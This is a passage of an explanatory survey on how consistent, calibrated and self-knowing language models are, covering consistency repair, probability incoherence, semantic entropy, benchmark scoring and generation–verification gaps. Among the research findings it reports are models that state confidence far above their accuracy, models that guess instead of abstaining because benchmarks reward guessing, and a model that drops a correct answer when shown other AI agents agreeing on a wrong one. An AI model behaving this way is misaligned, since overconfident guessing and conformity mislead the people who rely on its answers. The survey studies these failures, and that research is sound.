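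Writing thousands of rules by hand is impractical for a general-purpose system. ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) instead estimates the rules with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. ConCoRD can also choose between several candidate answers. In one example, a model's first choice for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The NLI model detects the conflict, and the solver switches Afghanistan's capital to the model's second choice, Kabul.

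On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised the smaller Macaw model's F1 score from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. With the hand-made rules in place of the estimated ones, the answers were slightly more consistent, at 0.934, but less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.862.

Researchers have since applied repair methods to larger models. "Logical Consistency Under Pressure" also uses an NLI model to find contradictions, and reports average gains across 17 models of 6.6 points in set-level consistency and 2.8 points in accuracy. Much of the consistency gain may come from better accuracy. If errors were independent, a model whose accuracy rose from 83% to 85.8% would answer 55% of the sets perfectly instead of 49%.

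Salla and colleagues got a much larger improvement with almost no change in accuracy. They wrote 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access control, each with its premises and five to eight questions. The language model translates each answer into a logical formula, and a solver checks it against the premises and the earlier answers. If they conflict, the model receives the conflicting statements and revises its answer. The share of consistent sets of answers rose from 56% to 94%. The share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so the improvement did not come from giving that answer more often. The test portion contained only 39 of the 390 files, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. *LogicVault* describes a similar system that keeps its formulas from one question to the next, as BeliefBank did with its sentences.

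### Contradictions within one text

A reader is most likely to notice a contradiction when both halves are in the same reply. The best-known figures for this problem measure contradictions between a sentence in a reply and an alternative the model generated separately. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had four models write 360 encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. For each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text again and asked for another sentence about the same point. ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, but gave 1960 on the second attempt. Wikipedia gives 1957.

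The share of sentences for which they found such a conflict ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Only one sentence of each pair appears in the finished description, so these figures don't mean that a reader would find a contradiction in every fifth or sixth sentence. The method is closer to asking a model the same question twice than to checking a finished text for contradictions. Mündler and colleagues left contradictions between different parts of a text for future work.

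They had a model delete the disputed detail, which left the statement that Freeman was born in the United States. This removes an error but does not establish the right date. When ChatGPT both wrote and edited the text, the method eliminated 89.5% of the contradictions.

In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) test whether what they call a model's beliefs stay stable as its context gets longer. More accurate models usually appear more consistent, so they wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. Increasing a model's size did not by itself improve its consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. The same training increased the number of logical failures. Evidently, one kind of consistency can improve while another gets worse, so a single score can't represent both.

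In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations with a guessing game in which the model must keep to a goal it never states. They conclude that current models often lack a stable internal representation to anchor their answers. The conversation contains no record of the original choice, so an answer may fit what the model has already written and still depart from that choice.

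### Contradiction and ignorance

Two contradictory answers can't both be right, but the model may still have stored the correct fact. Mündler and colleagues judged both sentences false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, which suggests that the model had not stored the correct fact in those cases. In the others, one of the two sentences may have been right. In the sparrow case, Macaw answered correctly about both premises but got the conclusion wrong.

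A tester can separate these cases by asking about each premise several times and then asking about the conclusion twice, once alone and once with the premises in the prompt. If the model reliably accepts the premises but reaches the conclusion only when the prompt includes them, it has the facts but doesn't combine them on its own. If it gets the conclusion wrong even with the premises in the prompt, it has failed to reason from them. The tester has reason to suspect a missing fact only if the model can't answer the questions about the premises.

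"Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models" includes a similar test. Repeating the premises in the prompt and comparing repeated answers reduced GPT-4's violation rate from 18.7% to 9.1%. The abstract gives only the combined effect, so the share due to the premises is unclear. Asking a model to reason step by step also reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. "Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries" found that step-by-step reasoning made contradictions rarer in deduction but more common in abduction (inferring a likely explanation from evidence).

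Tests that supply every fact give the clearest evidence that models fail to reason from facts they have. Lin and colleagues invented a map and described it in several ways. When they listed the coordinates of each place, GPT-4o made no errors about which places lay east or north of others. When they described each place only by its distance and direction from the previous one, GPT-4o got about 72% of the comparisons wrong, while o4-mini's error rate was at most 3.2%. The places were fictional, so GPT-4o's errors can't have come from gaps in its knowledge of geography.

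A model can sometimes correct a wrong answer when the prompt includes a related answer it got right. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but it correctly answered no when the prompt included its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. That information was already in the weights, and Kassner and colleagues could only speculate about why repeating it helped. It may have drawn the model's attention to the relevant fact, or clarified that "swallow" meant the bird.

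Consistency does not prove knowledge either. Lin and colleagues describe a hypothetical model whose answers place every country at the North Pole and give each an area of one square metre. These answers are perfectly consistent but useless. BeliefBank's solver made a correct answer wrong while trying to improve consistency. Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules together outweighed the stronger rule against calling a rat a feline, so the solver changed the answer to yes. Reminding a model of its earlier answers can also cause errors. After Macaw wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, Kassner and colleagues included that answer in the next prompt, and the model then answered that a poodle is not a dog.

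## Confidence and what agreement among answers proves

A model may state 70% confidence in an answer, its softmax output may give the answer a probability of 0.7, or seven out of ten samples may agree on the answer. Before relying on any of these numbers as a measure of confidence, a user needs to know whether it matches how often the model is right and whether it is consistent with the numbers the model gives for related questions.

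A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Testers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A model that gets 80% of a test right and assigns 80% confidence to every answer has an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes.

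The confidence that models put into words is often far too high. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) had 16 models rate their confidence in their own answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and the calibration error averaged 0.778. Their other figures imply that the models got about 15% of the questions right, so the average stated confidence was probably around 93%. Token probabilities can be better calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, though less so after post-training.

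Coherence is a separate property. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: none is negative, a certainty gets 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive alternatives is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, as when a model gives 0.9 to the Haçienda as the site of Oasis's first gig and 0.1 to all other venues combined.

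### Bets that lose either way

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and 0.5 to the negation. Suppose also that, for each statement, it will buy or sell a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true, at a price equal to the probability it assigned. The model would pay 1.20 for both tickets. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the tickets would return 1 and the model would lose 0.20 whichever it is. If the prices added up to 0.90 instead, a trader could buy both tickets from the model and gain 0.10.

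A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In the Boardwalk example, the trader sells the model half a ticket of each kind and gains 0.10. This is also the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities coherent, since lowering each by 0.10 gives 0.6 and 0.4. The measure doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it works even for events years away.

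Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a return in either range, although the first two add up to 0.7833. The average profit a bettor could guarantee from such inconsistencies ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared error of the forecasts) between 0.197 and 0.216.

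GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number on all five attempts for 95% of the questions, so random sampling explains little of its incoherence. Its answers to different questions were inconsistent with one another, which repeating any one question would not have revealed. Incoherence rose when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and the most disruptive remarks raised it about tenfold. When the model received all 14 questions at once, almost all the incoherence disappeared. It could evidently make the numbers agree when it answered the questions together, but its answers to separate questions did not come from one fixed set of probabilities.

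### A pull towards the middle

Incoherent probabilities often err in a regular way. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy or cold. They combined the answers into expressions that ought to equal zero:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

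P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The first expression has two added and two subtracted terms, and expressions of this kind were close to zero on average. The second has one more added term than subtracted, and expressions like it came out above zero. Expressions with two extra added terms deviated even more. People's judgments show the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none of the four models was coherent.

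A pull towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. In the account that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a reasoner with an underlying probability θ draws *N* imagined samples and blends them with a prior of strength β, so that the average judgment is:

(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β)

With *N* = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.1 becomes 0.17 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.83. Every judgment contains the same constant, β/(*N* + 2β), which is 0.083 here. In an expression that combines judgments, these constants cancel if it adds as many terms as it subtracts, and each surplus term leaves 0.083 uncancelled. The judgments for a statement and its negation add up to 1, but those for three mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every possibility add up to 1.08, so a test that uses only negation can miss the inconsistency.

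*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested both cases on 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. The two systems tested were Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open language model Qwen3.8-27B with thinking switched off. Jev's probabilities for a label and for its negation added up to a number that differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, while its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14.

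Jev gave single labels probabilities averaging 0.047 above the coherent 1/3, and gave "either of the other two" 0.043 less than the coherent 2/3. A pull towards 0.5 would shift both in these directions by about the same amount. It doesn't explain why "not X" came out slightly above 2/3, so the wording of the question must matter too.

Li and colleagues got different results from Qwen3.8-27B depending on how they measured its confidence. The probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation should sum to 1. When they were taken from the first token of a yes-or-no answer, the sum was off by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote the probability as a number, the error fell to 0.122, and it was more likely to accept both statements than to reject both. A reported confidence therefore means little without the method used to measure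 it. These results come from one fairly small model, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 handled such pairs almost perfectly.

### Whether coherence signals accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten rules to forecasts of real events by models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Their measure also uses guaranteed profit, but with a pricing scheme that counts violations near 0 and 1 more heavily. For a claim with probability *p* and a negation with probability *q*, it is:

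violation = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores about 0.01, the threshold set for failure. The pair from the Boardwalk example, 0.7 and 0.5, scores 0.043.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for the rule on conditional probabilities, though it was weak for some other rules. Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusts a model's probabilities to remove the guaranteed profit. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules they had optimised for, but not on the others, and they did not become more accurate. Consistency therefore seems to result from good forecasting, and imposing it afterwards doesn't add the knowledge a model lacks.

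Newer models pass the simplest checks, so Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder one, the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 0.6 chance of being careful, and its claims are true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. The probability that a given claim is true must then be:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

Potash gave seven models records such as a source's past reports, and asked for each of these numbers in a separate session. On average, the direct answer differed from the calculated one by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had a mismatch equivalent to about nine points near the middle of the scale. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence.

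In every model, larger mismatches went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two routes lead to different numbers, at least one of the numbers is wrong. But both routes can also lead to the same wrong number, so a match doesn't prove the number is right. The comparison used 90 items, so small differences in the models' ranking mean little, but the two leading models are clearly more coherent than the weakest three.

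### Semantic entropy

Most factual answers are short texts without a stated probability, so a tester has to estimate confidence from how much the answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, according to a language model that judges entailment.
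3. Divide the size of each group by the number of answers, which gives each meaning a probability *p*.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*.

If six answers name the Boardwalk, three the Haçienda and one the Cavern, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of 2.30 nats. Pairwise consistency, which summarises the same spread, is 40% for the 6–3–1 split. A refined version of the entropy measure also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

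High entropy is a sign of what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. But ten identical wrong answers form one group with a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the entropy is zero, as it is for ten identical right answers. Farquhar and colleagues recognised this limit and did not claim to detect errors that a model has learned consistently, such as common misconceptions.

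### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this blind spot matters. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If the most likely answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion weights and two sets of questions.

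| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own check of whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three on errors that vary and the worst on errors that don't. Its score can fall below 0.5 in the last column because those errors, by definition, hardly vary, while some correct answers do. Probes of the model's hidden states did better, but they also lost accuracy on self-consistent errors.

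Larger models made far fewer errors in which the wrong answer changed from one sample to the next. The number of self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. This was true of Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion weights and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Repeated sampling can't expose self-consistent errors, so it misses a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow. All these models date from 2024, and whether the trend continued in the much stronger systems of 2026 is an open question.

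The sampling temperature also affects which errors count as self-consistent. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At temperature 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the first answer is 21%. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and the chance rises to 83%. So some errors that count as self-consistent at 0.5 would vary at a higher temperature.

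Checking an answer against a second model can reveal errors that asking the same model repeatedly would miss. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Agreement between separately trained models is therefore better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among one model's answers, although it is misleading when both models have learned the same misconception.

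### Disturbing the context

Two methods from 2026 are meant to detect weaknesses that repeated sampling misses. The first, neighbourhood consistency, tests a model on related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 2,000 facts and paired each with about eight neighbours, such as its prerequisites and implications. The score is the share of right answers to the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. If a model always gets the main fact right, and gets three neighbours right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, it scores 0.71. A single neighbour that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

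Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Palis.

The drop was much smaller in the main tests, which used a milder disturbance. With one misleading contribution from other agents, Qwen3-30B lost 17.6% of its accuracy on the facts with the highest neighbourhood scores and 28.8% on those with the lowest. Three other models showed similar gaps. Facts seem harder to dislodge when a model also knows related facts, though the training text may also mention those facts more often.

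This method does not solve the problem of self-consistent errors. It needs the right answers in advance, and the tests covered only facts that the models already got right. The tests show that perfect agreement can hide how easily a right answer changes.

Xu and colleagues also tried to make new knowledge more robust. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B didn't know and trained it on many phrasings of each. They then froze one copy as a teacher and trained a second copy to match its probabilities when related, general or irrelevant text preceded the question. Ordinary training on paraphrases produced an accuracy of 92.4%, which fell to 30.9% under misleading context. The extra step raised these figures to 93.0% and 60.6%. Because this step reinforces whatever the teacher has learned, it would also make false information harder to correct.

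Measuring cross-contextual consistency requires no answer key. Wu and colleagues add a sentence before the question that is on the same topic but has no bearing on the answer. For example, they might precede "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" with a statement that artists can release an EP in any year of their career. They sample 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to the question with such additions. The consistency score is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

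On SimpleQA, this score separated right from wrong answers with a value of 0.823 on the coin-toss scale used above, against 0.792 for agreement among repeated samples. The values were 0.917 and 0.861 on simple arithmetic problems, but only 0.597 and 0.577 on school statistics questions. Calibration error on SimpleQA improved much more, falling from 0.393 to 0.166. But most SimpleQA answers were wrong, so any method that gives lower scores overall will look better calibrated there. The gain of 0.03 in separating right from wrong answers is a fairer measure of how much the added sentences help.

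Changing the context can expose an error that depends on the prompt's exact wording, but not one that the model repeats in every context. Wu and colleagues found questions that produced such repeated errors, especially in statistics, where many models kept to the same wrong answer.

### Scores that reward guessing

Even a model with useful estimates of its own uncertainty may guess instead of abstaining, because of the benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

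They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only if *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

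OpenAI illustrated the problem in September 2025 with the results of two of its smaller models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Of the two models, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. But when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 99% of the time, while GPT-5-thinking-mini did so 33% of the time and otherwise abstained. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. The models differ in more than how readily they abstain, and neither represents the leading systems of late 2026, but the comparison shows that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often a model guesses.

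The proposed scoring is only as reliable as the model's confidence. If a model is 95% confident in a false date and the threshold is 0.9, it will still answer despite the penalty. Penalties can make a model withhold uncertain guesses, but self-consistent errors are often the ones it is most confident about.

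## Explaining, producing and judging the same thing

A user who doubts a model's answer can ask the model whether it is true. This check can fail even on trivial questions. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, report that in September 2023 ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but replied "False" to the statement "7+8=15".

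The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it judges answers it is given. ChatGPT's error was a failure of judging, but later researchers have more often reported that models judge answers better than they produce them.

### Three kinds of gap

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. A factual gap is like the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. To produce a name, the model has to give each correct token in turn a higher probability than every other token in its vocabulary, whereas to judge one it only has to choose between "yes" and "no".

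In a computational gap, finding a solution takes more work than checking one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand is slow, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. In an aesthetic gap, a reader can recognise a fine sonnet but couldn't write one. Models can likewise prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it.

Only the factual kind bears directly on what a model has stored. A model can check a multiplication by doing it, but it can't calculate where Oasis played their first gig. Unless the prompt reveals the answer, the model has to judge a claim about the gig from parametric memory.

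Davidson and colleagues score generation as the probability that the model produces the right answer. Their verification score also depends on α, the share of the claims put to the model that are false:

verification = (1 − α) × share of true claims accepted + α × share of false claims rejected

The choice of false claims also matters, because rejecting "The capital of France is Banana" takes much less knowledge than rejecting "The capital of France is London".

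### Producing without understanding

A model that called every answer correct would always agree with itself. To prevent this, Li and colleagues also had the models write deliberately wrong answers, or shuffled the options before asking for a verdict, so that a model that guessed would agree with itself about half the time. GPT-4 agreed with itself 76% of the time on average across five tasks, ranging from 95% on trivia questions to 52% on a task that required keeping to an assigned persona. By this measure, GPT-4's factual answers were fairly stable, and most of its inconsistency was on other kinds of tasks.

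The researchers also trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, on its own output. The model answered questions and judged the answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the judgment agreed with the answer. After three rounds, average agreement had risen from 60% to 94%. On trivia, agreement rose from 80% to 96%, but the accuracy of the answers rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%, and that of the judgments from 65.4% to 69.6%. The training supplied no new facts, so on trivia it mainly made the model's answers and judgments agree more often, including when both were wrong. Accuracy improved much more on some other tasks.

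West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, made a different claim, that models can produce good work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They hypothesized that people who produce answers as good as a model's will do better than the model on tests of understanding.

One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. On ten of them, at least one model produced better answers than people did but was worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the wrong ones were obviously off the subject, but only 19% of the time when their errors were subtle. Models also made mistakes about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then said that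 the story mentioned only one design.

This is compatible with the finding that models judge better than they produce, because that finding compares a model's judging with its own producing, while this one compares models with people. Suppose a model produces the right answer 70% of the time and judges correctly 80% of the time, while people who also produce 70% judge correctly 95% of the time (these numbers are invented). The model judges better than it produces, but worse than people who produce equally well. West and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. The systems were more accurate at choosing pictures than at producing them, but less accurate than people at choosing, although different systems did the producing and the choosing.

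For part of the human comparison, West and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would score nearly 100% when answering questions about long texts they had written themselves. They suggest that the gap between models and people comes from training, which directly rewards reproducing text and rewards understanding only where it helps with that.

### Potemkin understanding

A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams depend on regularities like this. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and each misunderstanding has predictable effects. Someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule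 out every misunderstanding people actually have.

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of texts that no human interpretation except the correct one labels entirely correctly. Because the definition covers only human interpretations, a model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person does could pass the keystone questions and still get others wrong. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake village fronts that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

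The researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used definitions as keystones. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing an example that met given constraints, and editing a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but filled the gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

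| Model | Classification, published score | Classification errors | Writing errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
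| All seven | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification score is twice the error rate, so reading it as a percentage of wrong answers makes the failures look worse than they were. The error rate is doubled so that guessing on yes-or-no questions, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. An average of 0.55 therefore means that the models were 45% of the way from guessing to perfection. Writing and editing have no such 50% baseline, so their scores are plain error rates and should not be halved. Although classification looks worst on the published scores, it had the lowest error rate on average once its scores are converted back.

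A more basic objection is that people, too, can define things they can't apply, as when students memorise definitions for exams and then misuse the terms. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tests to people, so there is no human error rate to compare with the models'. They do offer examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, which supports the claim for those examples. Some of the labels are also debatable. For the psychology concepts, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A reader could disagree about a post without misunderstanding the bias in question, but such disagreement can't explain a failed rhyme.

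The researchers partly anticipated the objection about memorising. They tried stricter keystones, which required correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that these predicted later success only slightly better. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and even a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

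A model could misclassify an example because it has a stable but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce an example or a non-example of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. On average, the models' answers conflicted with the original request 11% of the time, which the paper reports as an incoherence score of 0.22. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself in fewer than 5% of cases, yet misclassified 27% of the examples supplied by others. It may have had stable but mistaken ideas, or its own examples may have been easier to classify.

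*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes the word "illusion". In people, the abilities to explain a concept, apply it and spot mistakes usually come together, so one is good evidence of the others. In a language model, each of these abilities may be real but poorly connected to the rest. The paper adds that a wrong answer can't show whether the circuitry for the right one is missing, unused, misapplied or overridden. On this account, a correct definition is still evidence of some knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's other answers than it would be for a person.

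### Recognising a fact before producing it

Facts are simpler to test than concepts, but a tester rarely knows how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues solved this by inventing facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote 150 facts on subjects such as medicine, politics and religion, with ten training sentences for each. They then trained a small version (3 to 4 billion weights) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 on these sentences.

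None of the training sentences was a question. In the tests, the model had to name the cure, accept the right cure when it appeared in the question, and reject a wrong one. The verification score was the average of the success rates on right and wrong cures.

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For part of training, the models judged the invented facts well above chance but could produce hardly any of them. This gap usually closed with more training, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training sentences, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

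Next, the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts from T-REx, the collection that Petroni and colleagues had used to test BERT. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts kept more of this ability to recognise them. A model that can no longer name the cure may therefore still hold some trace of the fact, which would be missed by testing only whether it can produce the name.

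Recognition can succeed on partial information, so it doesn't show that the whole fact has been retained. For example, someone who remembers only that a team won can reject any score in which it lost. A correct verdict is stronger evidence when the false options closely resemble the truth.

### Accepting both the old answer and the new

In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence about a fact and continued training. The models soon produced the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked about each answer separately, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

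They point out that nothing in the new sentences said the old answer was wrong. The way a model computes its output may be another reason. When it produces an answer, the candidates share a fixed total probability, so raising the new answer's probability lowers the old one's. When it judges the two answers in separate questions, "yes" shares probability only with "no", so learning to say yes to the new answer need not make the model less likely to say yes to the old one.

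Accepting both answers is a contradiction only when just one can be correct, as with the current holder of an office. A disease, for example, can have two cures. News reports often state who has taken an office without saying that the predecessor has left, so a model could learn to name the new prime minister and still agree that the old one is in office.

### Tests on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models had read, so they compared subjects that get different amounts of coverage. They asked models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery from 2002 to 2024. For the least-covered material, the models could neither produce nor recognise the right value. As coverage increased, recognition improved first, and for well-covered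 recent events the models did both well. They did both well further back in time for the share index than for basketball, and never fully did so for the lottery.

For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 with little thinking produced the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, for an average accuracy of 84%. Guessing would average 50%, so 84% is 68% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. The model was therefore better at verifying scores than at producing them, even after adjusting for guessing.

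Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each claim separately. Multiplying the rates, which assumes that the two verdicts are independent, gives these chances:

| Verdict | Chance |
|---|---|
| Accepts only the right score | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% |
| Accepts only the wrong score | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 = 10% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 = 18% |

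Checking both claims clearly helps here, but it would be less useful to someone whose claims were nearly always right. If only one claim in ten is false, the model's verdicts are right 81% of the time, while accepting every claim unchecked would be right 90%.

More thinking made no meaningful difference to how often the models produced the right answer, or to their overall verification score. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept any claim, true or false, and the Gemini models less likely to. Smaller versions had wider gaps. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, reasonably declined to produce most of the obscure facts, since it rarely knew them, but it still judged claims about them.

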